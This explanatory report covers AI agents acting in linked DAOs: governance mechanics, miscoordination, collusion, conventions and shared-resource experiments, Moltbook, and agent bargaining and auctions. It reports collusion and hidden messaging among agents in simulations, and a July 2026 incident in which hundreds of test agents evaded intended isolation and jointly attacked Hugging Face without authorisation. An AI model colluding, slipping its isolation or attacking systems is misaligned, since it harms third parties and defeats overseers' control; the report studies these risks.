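# AI agents across linked DAOs: coordination, collusion and cascading failure

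## DAOs, AI agents and the links between organisations

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a body whose members make decisions by voting, using software that records or carries out the votes. The software consists of smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly) that run as written once their conditions are met. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) dates DAOs' rise to prominence to the summer of 2020, when several financial services, including the token exchange Uniswap, released tokens that gave their users votes. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues, 2026) uses "autonomous" to mean that members are free to act without asking anyone's permission; the word does not refer to AI.

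AI agents now advise and vote in some DAOs. DAOs hold one another's tokens, trade in the same markets and rely on the same data, so an agent's action in one DAO can affect others. Nobody appears to have documented AI agents colluding across several DAOs. Researchers have mostly studied parts of the problem separately, in human-run DAOs, laboratory markets and populations of AI agents, and it is often unclear how well findings from one setting apply to another.

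### One proposal, from forum to execution

Uniswap lets people swap tokens against pools of tokens that other users, the liquidity providers, deposit in return for a fee. Its DAO votes with UNI, a governance token, which is a tradable token that gives its holder votes (here one per token). On 10 November 2025 Uniswap Labs (2025), the company that develops the software, published a plan called UNIfication. Adams, Ng and Walsh (2025) put it to the DAO's forum in *UNIfication Proposal*. The plan would divert part of the trading fee to the protocol and use it to "burn", or permanently destroy, UNI. It would also burn 100 million UNI from the treasury, the assets that the DAO owns and spends by vote, and use the treasury to pay Labs a growth budget of 20 million UNI a year.

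People can still change a proposal easily while it is on the forum. Uniswap's *Governance Process*, in the April 2026 version, requires at least seven days there. One group of commenters asked whether liquidity providers, whose share on one set of pools would drop from 0.30% of each trade to 0.25%, might leave for rival exchanges. Another commenter doubted that the incentives were aligned, because Labs has venture investors to satisfy and could realise the gains on its UNI only by selling, which would shrink its stake in the project. A developer asked about security audits and learned that one more round was coming.

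The proposal then goes to an off-chain vote on Snapshot, a website that counts token-weighted votes without a blockchain transaction for each. The vote runs for five days, and a proposal needs 10 million UNI in favour to advance. Off-chain votes are cheap and easy to use, but Balietti and colleagues point out that a DAO may decline to honour the result, that parallel votes may run on different platforms, and that someone could tamper with the underlying database. Another weakness is that the terms can change after the vote. After UNIfication's off-chain vote, a two-person committee negotiated the services agreement with Labs, and the final text deviated from the letter of intent that voters had seen, so those who had approved the letter needed to read the agreement too.

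The on-chain vote is the binding one, and by then the proposal is executable code. Adams, Ng and Walsh listed eight function calls that a "yes" vote would trigger: one to burn the 100 million UNI, three to switch on the fees, one to release two years of growth budget in instalments, and three to sign agreements on behalf of the DAO's legal entity. The DAO can still cancel instalments that are not yet due. L2BEAT, a research organisation that votes in several DAOs, reported in the *UNIfication Proposal* thread that it had checked the calls against the published specification before voting in favour, which the process does not require voters to do.

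L2BEAT is a delegate, which is a person, organisation or program that casts votes lent to it by token holders. Delegation matters because holding tokens is often not enough to vote. Arbitrum, a DAO that governs a blockchain network built on Ethereum, tells holders to assign their voting power to themselves or somebody else before a proposal goes live, because otherwise they cannot vote on it.

Voting on UNIfication ran from 19 to 25 December, according to The Block (2025). Coinspeaker reports 125,342,017 UNI in favour and 742 against. It also gives a price of $5.89 and a market value of $3.72 billion, which imply about 632 million UNI in circulation, so turnout was around 20% of the circulating supply. The proposal easily cleared the threshold of 40 million UNI in favour. That threshold is only about 6% of the circulating supply, so a fairly small bloc can decide a vote when most holders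 stay away.

An approved proposal then waits two days in a timelock, a contract that delays the action so that people can notice it and react. MEXC's *Uniswap Executes 100 Million UNI Token Burn After Governance Approval* dates the burn to 27 December at 20:33 UTC, 47 days after the proposal was published. Under the April 2026 rules, the process takes at least 23 days. Arbitrum Foundation's *The lifecycle and anatomy of an Arbitrum Improvement Proposal (AIP)* describes a similarly slow process, with a week of discussion and another week for the preliminary vote.

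UNIfication's contracts could work with information already on the blockchain, but a contract that lends money against collateral usually needs a price from elsewhere. It gets that price from an oracle, a service that supplies outside facts to smart contracts. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that an oracle can ensure that a weather report came from a given website, but the contract still depends on the website being right about the weather.

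### What AI agents do in DAOs

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and can act, for instance by sending transactions. To act on a blockchain, it needs a wallet, which is essentially a secret number, called the private key, that its holder uses to sign transactions. The network checks the signature but not whether a person or a program produced it. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, compares the key to a bearer asset because whoever possesses it controls the funds.

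How much an agent can do depends on its access to the key that signs transactions. In Algithami's classification, the most limited agents only read the blockchain. Others draft or simulate transactions, act under delegated authority, or sign on their own. Programmable wallets can give an agent limited authority, because their code can refuse a transaction that breaks a rule, such as a daily spending cap. These limits matter more here than in most software because a language model may give different answers to the same input, and transactions recorded on the ledger cannot be undone.

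In practice, summarising is the least contentious job. In *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*, Event Horizon, a project that runs a pool of voting power in Arbitrum, lists forum summaries, sentiment analysis and voting among the features it has already shipped. A user creates an agent, which receives a small slice of the pool's votes and casts them in line with the user's general preferences unless the user overrides it. The pool was backed by a delegation of 7 million ARB, Arbitrum's governance token, which delegates debated in *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*. The pool also opened a vote on a Uniswap rule change on 3 March 2026, according to Goverland's *[UNISWAP] [RFC] Governance Process Upgrade* (2026), a record on a site that tracks DAO votes. *DAO-AI*, by Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025), tested an AI voter on more than 3,000 real proposals,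 but only in simulation.

Claims that AI agents already trade and manage DAOs' funds at scale deserve some suspicion, because dated and well-documented cases are hard to find. Algithami includes both tasks among those that agents could automate, which is a claim about capability. Hammond, Chan and colleagues wrote in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (February 2025) that groups of AI agents were already trading million-dollar assets, but they were describing finance in general. The treasury work on public record looks more conventional. For example, Goverland's *Transfer 8,500 ETH from the Treasury to ATMC’s ETH Treasury Strategies* proposes handing most of Arbitrum's idle ether (Ethereum's currency) to a treasury management council that had earned just over 43 ETH since May 2025. Allen and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that AI and crypto were still in the very early stages of meaningful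 integration.

### Four links, and a small example

A multi-DAO system is a set of DAOs with at least one of four links between them.

Token holdings are the most direct link between DAOs. A DAO whose treasury holds another DAO's governance tokens can vote in that DAO, which is called metagovernance. *Uniswap Protocol*, by the research group Other Internet, describes an early case in which a protocol called Voltz proposed giving some of its tokens to Uniswap's treasury. Other Internet planned a committee to vote with such holdings.

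DAOs can also share voters. L2BEAT voted on Uniswap's UNIfication proposal, and Event Horizon's team, in *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, looked forward to working alongside L2BEAT in Arbitrum. Event Horizon's pool spans the same two DAOs, since it also took up Goverland's *[ARBITRUM] Consolidate Idle USDC to the ATMC’s Stablecoin Balance*, a treasury proposal. A delegate who votes in several DAOs can bring the same mistake or hidden interest to each of them.

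Shared markets link DAOs even when their members don't know of each other. If two treasuries hold the same token, a large sale by one lowers the value of the other. Shared data also links DAOs. When several DAOs' contracts read the same oracle, a wrong price from the oracle's source reaches all of them at about the same time, even though the oracle works as guaranteed.

The links differ in speed. Influence through holdings and voters requires a vote, which takes weeks, while changes in prices and data take effect within minutes or less. A loss can therefore spread from one DAO to another long before either could vote on a response.

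In a hypothetical system, three DAOs have each issued 100 million governance tokens, and each usually has a turnout of 20%.

- Alder runs an exchange. Its token is ALD.
- Birch makes loans against ALD as collateral. If the price of ALD falls too far, Birch's contracts sell the borrower's ALD on Alder's exchange.
- Cedar is an investment fund whose treasury holds 8 million ALD.

One AI agent, the shared delegate, casts 3 million votes in Alder and 3 million in Birch. Birch and Cedar both take the price of ALD from a single oracle. In a typical Alder vote, holders cast 20 million votes, of which Cedar has 40% and the shared delegate 15%. Neither has a majority alone, but together they have 11 million votes, enough to win with 11% of the tokens in existence.

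### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by whether we want the agents to cooperate and how far their goals agree.

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The same kind of failure can happen in a DAO using ordinary technology. Suppose Birch runs two agents, each with orders to keep a reserve at 1,000 ETH. When the reserve drops to 800, each agent follows its orders and buys 200 ETH, so Birch ends up with 1,200.

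Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean any outcome, among agents whose goals partly overlap, where at least one could have done better without any other doing worse. Alder and Birch might pay rewards to attract the same depositors, each raising its offer to match the other, until the deposits are split as they were at the start and both treasuries are poorer. Hammond and colleagues cite a test in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture and a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of runs. The test used models from 2024, so the figure is not an estimate for today's agents.

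Collusion is unwanted cooperation. For example, Cedar could vote for Alder to pay the shared delegate's operator a generous fee, and in return the delegate could vote for Alder to give Cedar a grant. Their combined 11 million votes would pass both motions at the expense of the other ALD holders.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion arise from the agents' goals, so greater competence may make them worse. Seven risk factors can contribute to all three failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has) and weaknesses in multi-agent security.

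Collusion is also the hardest of the three to recognise, because the agents' behaviour alone does not show whether they are colluding. If ALD is falling and its large holders agree not to sell, Birch's borrowers benefit because their collateral keeps its value and they avoid forced sales. But a newcomer who buys ALD that week pays a price that the pact has propped up. Whether the pact is mutual aid or price-fixing depends on whether the rules were meant to protect the buyer's claim to a competitive price. A DAO's contracts, which count votes and move tokens, may contain no rule about this.

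UNIfication comes close to collusion, but the label seems wrong. Holders of 125 million UNI acted together to take a sixth of the fee on one set of pools away from liquidity providers, and a provider without UNI had no vote. This was cooperation at a third party's expense, but Hammond and colleagues add that collusion is generally secretive and tends to break some law, rule or ethical standard. The UNI holders acted in public, and the protocol had expressly left the fee switch to their vote.

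With AI agents, there may be no forum thread to consult. Hammond and colleagues note that it can be hard to ascribe any intent to a simple trading algorithm. They add that collusion is usually called explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they don't, but that this distinction may not hold for agents that communicate in ways unlike ours. Agents can also make matching decisions because of a common cause. Two delegates built on the same model might vote alike in Alder for years without exchanging a message, and the outvoted holders would find it hard to tell whether anyone had colluded against them.

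## How many agents coordinate without a leader

Agents that share neither a model nor a way to talk can still end up acting together, because each can respond to what the others have already done. Biologists call this stigmergy, which means coordination through traces that agents leave in a shared environment. In the standard example, an ant that has found food leaves a scent on its way home. Other ants tend to follow the scent and add to it, and soon most of the colony walks the same path, even though no ant has compared the paths or given an order. Computer scientists use the term swarm intelligence for this kind of problem-solving, in which many agents follow local rules without a central controller.

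### How a trail grows and fades

Suppose two paths lead to food and carry trails of strength s₁ and s₂. In a simple model, each ant takes the first path with probability

P₁ = s₁ᵃ / (s₁ᵃ + s₂ᵃ)

The exponent a measures how strongly ants prefer the stronger trail. If a is 1, ants divide in proportion to the scent, and a small lead tends to stay small. If a is 2 and the trails have scent strengths of 1.1 and 1.0, the squares are 1.21 and 1.00, so the first path attracts 1.21/2.21 of the ants, or about 55%. This is more than its 52% share of the scent (1.1/2.1), so the new scent these ants leave increases the first path's lead.

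A fixed fraction of the scent also evaporates each round, while ants add new scent to whichever path they use. If 10% evaporates per round and the ants lay down just enough to replace it, the first trail's share rises only from 52.4% to 52.6% after one round. But the lead compounds, and on average the share reaches about 65% after 20 rounds and 91% after 40.

Fading lets the colony stop following trails that no longer lead to food. When the food runs out, ants stop renewing the trail, and after 22 rounds only a tenth of the scent remains. Without evaporation, the trail would keep drawing ants to an empty spot. Old scent would also build up, so each new trip would have less influence and the colony would respond more and more slowly to changes. Fading also favors shorter paths, because ants complete more trips on them in the same time and renew their scent more often.

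However, fading doesn't remove a bad trail that ants still use. Suppose the colony has settled on a long path with a trail of 2.1 when a shorter one opens, and a few wandering ants give the shorter path a trail of 0.1. With a = 2, only about one ant in 440 will take it. The new trail loses 0.01 per round to evaporation and gains less than 0.001, even if we double the scent from each trip to reward the shorter distance. The new trail soon vanishes, so the colony keeps using the long path because it came first.

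### Transactions as traces

Agents on a public blockchain leave traces, since anyone can read the transactions they send and the balances they hold. An agent looking for somewhere to lend money might take a large balance in a lending pool as a sign that others consider the pool safe. If it deposits there, it raises the balance that the next agent sees. Suppose Birch, the lender in the earlier example, holds deposits of 1.1 million and a rival holds 1.0 million. If agents respond to balances as the ants do with a = 2, Birch gets 55% of new deposits, and its lead grows even if no agent has compared the two lenders' contracts. A safer lender that opens later would have trouble attracting deposits, as the short path had trouble attracting ants.

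These traces also cross the boundaries between DAOs. An agent that works for Cedar can follow the trades of one that works for Alder, even if the two DAOs share no members and never communicate.

Traces on a blockchain don't fade on their own as an ant's trail does. Transactions stay on the ledger permanently, and a balance falls only when somebody moves the money, so old traces lose influence only if the agents reading them discount them. An agent that looks only at the past week's transactions ignores old trails, while one that looks at all-time totals may follow a trail whose makers left years ago. Traces are also easier to fake than an ant's trail, which an ant can lay only by walking the path. One person can make a pool look busy by sending funds back and forth between several wallets.

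The analogy with ants has limits, because agents built on language models can plan and model one another, which ants can't. An agent that sees a trail forming can buy before the crowd arrives, or lay a trail to mislead others. It can also consider why a large holder sold before deciding whether to sell.

But ants differ from each other. Some always stray from the trail, and these strays discover better paths. Agents that share one underlying model may all react to the same trace in the same way, so a group of them could have fewer strays than its size suggests. They might even rush to the same pool before any trail exists. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining how coordination without a leader is possible than for predicting what AI agents will do. Predicting that requires experiments on the agents themselves.

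### Agreeing on a convention

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether language-model agents can settle on a shared convention without being asked to. They used the naming game, a standard experiment on how groups come to agree on a word. Each population had 24 agents, all running the same model. At each step, the program picked two agents at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise both lost 50. Each agent could see its last five interactions and its score over them. The instructions didn't mention a wider population, and nothing rewarded agreement across the group.

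The populations still agreed on a single letter, by the fifteenth round with three of the four models and later with the oldest, Llama-2-70b-Chat. Populations of 200 agents converged at a comparable speed. The mechanism resembles an ant trail, with memory in place of scent. In one set of tests, an agent that had just matched its partner repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that had failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. Each success therefore made the winning letter more common in other agents' memories, while older choices faded because agents remembered only their last five interactions.

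More surprisingly, the agents developed a bias toward one letter as they interacted. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents running on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct began without a measurable preference, choosing M 50.8% of the time, but by their third interaction they chose it 56.3% of the time. The bias came from how agents handled mixed experience. Agents that had failed first with M and then with Q went back to M in 85% of cases, while those that had failed first with Q and then with M went back to Q in only 45%. Testing a single agent with an empty memory would have missed this bias, so a DAO that vets its agents one at a time could miss a similar one.

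Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn conventions. They started with populations in which every agent remembered only one letter, and added agents that always used the other. Once this committed minority was large enough, everyone else switched. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25% of the group. Among the AI agents, it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with. Llama-3.1 populations abandoned their weaker letter with no committed minority.

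The 2% figure amounts to only one agent in a population of 48. It comes from Llama-3-70B-Instruct agents that remembered three interactions, while agents on the other models remembered five and were in populations of 24, so some of the range may reflect these differences in set-up. Nor is 2% an estimate of the share of agents needed to capture a DAO. In the experiment, the letters had no consequences, every agent gained equally from a match, and pairs met at random. DAOs weight votes by tokens, and their members usually care which proposal wins.

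Critics also objected that the models may have read about such experiments in training and replayed them. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answered that their populations developed biases that individual agents lacked, and that committed minorities produced tipping points that matched theory and human experiments. The first answer seems much better than the second. It is hard to see what text could have taught the agents to prefer M to Q after two failures, but a model that had memorised the literature would also match its predictions about tipping points. The dispute matters for prediction because agents that replay a famous game might not converge in an unfamiliar one.

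### Sharing a resource that can run out

Every player in the naming game gains from a match. Agents that share a resource have a harder problem, because each gains by taking more, while the group gains if all hold back. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim to study this problem. GovSim is the test with a fishery, a pasture and a polluted river that Hammond and colleagues cite.

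In the fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, the program reveals them, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills, so the group can keep fishing at that rate indefinitely. If each takes 12 tons, just two more, 40 remain and grow to 80. The next month 20 remain and grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons from a lake that holds 40, and the fish run out.

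Piatti and colleagues ran fifteen models for up to 12 months. GPT-4o did best, with a survival rate of 53.3%, the figure that Hammond and colleagues cite. Most of the smaller models destroyed the resource in the first month. Agents that could communicate overused the resource 21% less. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, though in some of these runs the original agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

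Piatti and colleagues attribute the failure of so many groups to the agents' inability to think through the long-run effects of their catches. Survival time was closely correlated with skill at forming beliefs about other agents (0.83), and groups lasted longer when agents were prompted to ask what would happen if everyone acted as they did. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) provides evidence that this explanation is incomplete and that knowing the sustainable catch doesn't ensure a group will stick to it. It covers eleven models, including GPT-5, in a shared-resource game where some agents hold more power than others. GPT-4o and o3 combined accurate reasoning with long survival, but o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B reasoned almost perfectly on several of the test questions and still ran the resource down sooner.

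Rules might close the gap. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents in the GovSim fishery write their own laws as short computer programs. Software checked each law in a trial run, the agents voted on it, and approved laws ran in every later round. This experiment resembles a DAO more closely than the others in this area, although it is a simulation with five voters and no money at stake.

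Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round and drops out if it can't cover a shortfall from savings. Rehm tested eight models from 2025 and 2026, mostly small or mid-sized, on three versions of the lake. The lake's capacity stayed at 100 in the first version and fell to 65 in the second and 56 in the third, where the sustainable catch of 28 units can't feed five agents. "Intact survival" below means that the group lasted all 12 rounds and no agent dropped out through poverty, though the group may have voted to remove a member.

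| Version of the lake | Intact survival without laws | Intact survival with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful fish | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough over the whole game | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five agents | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Each figure comes from 40 runs. The gain in the first row is promising but no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrects for six comparisons (p = 0.21). Groups without laws failed almost half the time even when fish were plentiful, so the problem persists in newer models. The percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Piatti and colleagues, whose agents did not need a minimum catch.

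In the third version, agents could have saved most of the group by removing a member early. They often proposed this but then voted it down. Across the main runs, 17% of proposals were laws whose trial run named somebody for removal, and 1.6% of those laws passed. Self-interest was part of the reason. Agents running on Qwen 3.5 122B approved their own proposed law 85% of the time when it applied to another agent, but 3% when it applied to themselves.

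Approval also depended on a law's wording and timing. Rehm took one removal law and changed only when it would take effect. When the removal was immediate and the summary of the trial run named the victim, 8% of ballots approved the law, compared with 55% when the removal was deferred to a future crisis and the summary showed no victim. Giving voters the full source code did not close the gap, even though most of them described the removal correctly in their own words. A check like L2BEAT's, which compared the UNIfication code with its specification, would not have helped these voters, because most already understood what the code did.

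A shared reserve made the choice largely unnecessary. When Rehm gave the group a treasury of 100 units at the start, the share of groups that survived the third version rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven surviving groups kept all five members. The agents still had to pass a law to distribute the money. Letting the agents reason for longer also produced a 27.5% survival rate, but every surviving group did so by removing a member.

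### When the group misleads its members

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 ways in which agents that do their own jobs competently can produce a bad result together. Five involve agents exploiting incentives or private information, two involve groups settling on a wrong belief, and five involve teams that fail to clarify, renegotiate or reassign work when they should. The remaining three are overuse of shared resources, hidden messages, and the gradual distortion of a message as agents pass it along. The project's summary, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and Wang, 2025), lists the models as GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

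In one simulated market, sellers kept prices high in 4 of 15 runs. Another simulation had three agents, A, B and C, queue for a computer. Each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours of computer time cost $30 each, and later hours cost $150. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. After finishing its first stage, A moved C to the front in four of six trials and never moved B. C often did the same for A. When these moves were free, A and C tended to use up all 20 cheaper hours, and B could not finish. Charging $80 per move made the alliance between A and C short-lived.

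Huang and colleagues count this as monopolisation, and in some trials A does reason about creating an ally. But that classification is less clear because, without any favours, no agent would have finished. The three agents would spend 18 hours at the lower price on their first stages. None could then fit the second stage into the two hours left at that price, or use the $500 reward from the first stage to pay the $600 it would cost at the higher price. The alliance let two agents finish. B was treated badly, but a ban on alliances would have left A and C worse off without helping B.

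The experiments on group belief are easier to interpret. In one, seven agents searched popular outlets for a news story and three checked specialist sources. The story was false but had attracted more attention than the correction. Another agent, told to summarise the evidence and decide whether the story was true, read all the reports over five rounds. It declared the story true in 6 of 10 runs.

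In a second test, a moderator had to choose between two fixes for a faulty phone after hearing from analysts who had read customer reviews and engineers who had found the actual bug. In some runs, Huang and colleagues gave the moderator an initial view that opposed the majority. When seven engineers outnumbered three analysts, the moderator switched to the correct fix by the last round in 75% of runs. When seven analysts outnumbered three engineers, it abandoned the correct fix in every run. The moderator followed the majority whether or not the majority was right, and repeated opinions acted like the scent on an ant trail. If the seven analysts had all relied on the same reviews, their agreement was little more evidence than one opinion, but the moderator seems to have counted it as seven.

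Warnings against collusion or unfairness often failed to stop agents from exploiting each other when the rules of the environment still made it profitable. When agents were assigned roles, they divided work well if the assignments were very clear or very vague. They did worst if the assignments were partly specified, because their attempts to adapt clashed with their instructions.

The abstract calls such failures frequent, which is fair for some of the simulations but probably too strong as a general claim. Most conditions had ten runs or fewer, and small changes in the prompt made a large difference. Huang and colleagues also designed each scenario to give a particular failure a chance to occur. The results show what groups of current agents can do, but give little idea of how often they would do it in ordinary use. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) similarly notes that validation, or showing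 that a simulation matches reality, remains the central problem for such models.

### Moltbook

Moltbook seemed to offer a way round that problem by providing an entire society of AI agents outside the laboratory. It is a discussion site similar to Reddit that opened on 28 January 2026, and only AI agents are supposed to post there. Over 150,000 agents registered within three days. They debated their own consciousness, founded a religion with crustacean symbols and wrote manifestos against humanity. Screenshots of these posts spread around the world.

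Much of it was probably the work of people. Fortune (2026) reported that Wiz, a security company, had found 17,000 humans behind the site's 1.5 million agents. Wiz's Gal Nagli wrote that the site had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI or to a person with a script (quoted in Fortune, 2026). But an agent with an owner can still act on its own, so the ratio of accounts to people doesn't show who decided what to post.

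Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate which accounts were acting autonomously and which were influenced by humans. The software that most agents used woke them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, whereas a person will prompt it at irregular times. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their mean, and classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also traced six viral themes to the accounts that started them, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

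Irregular timing is only indirect evidence of human involvement. An agent may post at odd times because something interesting happened, and a person can write a script that posts on a regular schedule. Li found no association between an account's timing and either its content or its owner's profile, so the main check on the method is a 44-hour shutdown. When the site returned, 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But owners had to log their agents in again by hand, so the test identifies accounts with attentive owners, whether or not those owners wrote the posts. The claim that people drove the most famous episodes looks well supported, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

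*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found little sign that the agents influenced one another. The average topic of discussion settled quickly, but individual agents kept writing in their own way and barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they talked to. No lasting leaders emerged, and the agents had no shared view of who was influential. However, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), which analysed over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents, found many of the statistical patterns of human forums. A few agents and posts attracted most of the activity, and interest in a post decayed with time.

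The two findings are compatible. If agents mostly read whatever the site puts at the top, popular posts will become more popular and old ones will fade, much as trails do, even if no agent changes its opinion. In the naming game, agents had a reason to match each other and remembered whether they had, while Moltbook rewarded neither agreement nor consistency. That difference may explain why 24 agents in a laboratory formed a convention and the much larger crowd on Moltbook did not.

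Moltbook has since become quieter and more concentrated, and Meta bought it in March. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), from the Brazilian magazine Exame, analysed 24,538 posts and found that ten accounts had written 52% of its sample from June to September, compared with 6% for the ten busiest accounts in the viral phase. Moltbook reports 2.92 million registered agents, but only 214,000 of them have a verified human owner. A DAO that measures support for an idea by counting wallets would face the same difficulty, because a thousand wallets may belong to one person.

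### The Hugging Face incident

Clearer evidence of agents organising themselves comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

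These counts are approximate. The investigators' data missed a small part of the activity, and there was so much data that they relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of it. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. These limitations cast little doubt on the finding that hundreds of agents joined a common effort that their developer had not authorised.

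The agents all belonged to one company and were in the same set of tests. Agents that work for Alder, Birch and Cedar would have different owners and partly opposed goals, so they would have less reason to help each other. But a public ledger would let them see what the others are doing from the start, an ability OpenAI had tried to deny its agents.

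## How agents coordinate through markets

Agents with different owners can also coordinate without studying each other's transactions, because their trades change the prices that all of them face. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar rent computing time from the same suppliers, and Cedar's agent suddenly needs a lot of it. Its purchases push the price from $2 to $3 an hour. Alder's agent postpones a job that can wait. Birch's agent pays the higher price for an urgent job, and a supplier switches on idle machines. The scarce hours go to the urgent work, although nobody outside Cedar knows why the price rose.

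A price leaves out costs that neither the buyer nor the seller has to pay. Carbon emissions from the machines harm people outside the trade, and the price reflects this harm only if a tax or law makes the supplier pay for it. Prices also carry less information when few people trade, since one holder who sells to raise cash can move the price as much as bad news would. Traders can also be wrong, and if enough of them believe a planted rumour about Alder, the price of ALD will fall until better-informed traders buy.

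AI agents may weaken markets further, because a price is most informative when it combines many independent judgements. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites early evidence that demand from AI agents is more uniform than human demand, and that updating a model can shift market shares substantially. But different models can make quite different choices. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models the same hotel-booking tasks, and the average price of the rooms each model chose ranged from $247 to $393 a night. The variety of models in a market may therefore matter more than the number of agents.

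### Bargaining and auctions

In the simplest market, two agents haggle. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company ran in December 2025 for its employees' belongings. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, first interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents posted listings, exchanged offers in ordinary language and closed deals without consulting the employees. One agent listed a worn folding bike at $75, another offered $55, and they settled on $65. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

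Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its results. These were friendly trades among colleagues, so they are weak evidence of how agents would bargain against a determined opponent. But they suggest that a DAO with a weaker agent could lose a little on every deal without its members noticing.

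If several agents want the same thing, an auction can replace haggling. In a first-price auction, each agent submits a bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. An agent that bids its full value gains nothing by winning, so it has a reason to bid less, which economists call shading. Suppose two agents compete for a slot on a computer. Each privately values the slot at somewhere between $0 and $100, with every value equally likely, and one agent expects its rival to bid half its value. A bid of b dollars, up to 50, then wins with probability b/50, so an agent with value v expects to gain

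(v − b) × b/50

This is largest when b = v/2. Bidding half is therefore the best response to a rival that does the same.

The agent that values the slot more still wins if both shade their bids by the same proportion, but it can lose if they shade by different proportions. For example, if Cedar's agent values the slot at $100 and bids $55, while Birch's values it at $80 and bids $60, Birch wins and the slot produces $20 less value than it could have. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) finds that such losses are often much smaller in simulated agent markets than worst-case theory allows, especially when the competing models are close in ability. This is encouraging for simple auctions, provided the bidders do not collude on prices.

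### Paying another agent

Once two agents agree on a price, one has to pay the other, often without any history between them. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li et al., 2026) describes PAN Network, a project that covers the whole process from finding a service to negotiating a price and paying. It combines two standards, ERC-8004 and x402. ERC-8004 provides registries where an agent can look up another agent's identity and reputation. The x402 standard handles payment over the web. A seller's server answers a request with a price, and the buyer's agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached.

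Most of this infrastructure is immature. Xia and colleagues counted 13 Ethereum standards written directly for AI or agents, and only two had reached final status. However, developers often deploy standards that are still drafts.

Because blockchain payments are final, a buyer that pays first risks receiving nothing. A smart contract can hold the money until the seller delivers, which works well when the contract can check delivery itself, as with a transfer of tokens. But if Birch's agent buys a risk report, the contract needs an oracle to judge whether the report is good.

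### The constant-product market maker

On Uniswap, an agent can trade with a pool of two tokens without finding a partner or negotiating. A contract called an automated market maker sets the price from the amounts in the pool. In the classic design, the product of the two reserves stays constant during a trade, leaving fees aside:

x × y = k

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ALD and 1,000 of a dollar-backed token, so k is 1,000,000. An agent wants 100 ALD, which would leave 900 in the pool. The pool must then hold 1,000,000/900, or about 1,111 dollars, so the agent pays about 111. In general, buying an amount d from a reserve y costs

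x × d / (y − d)

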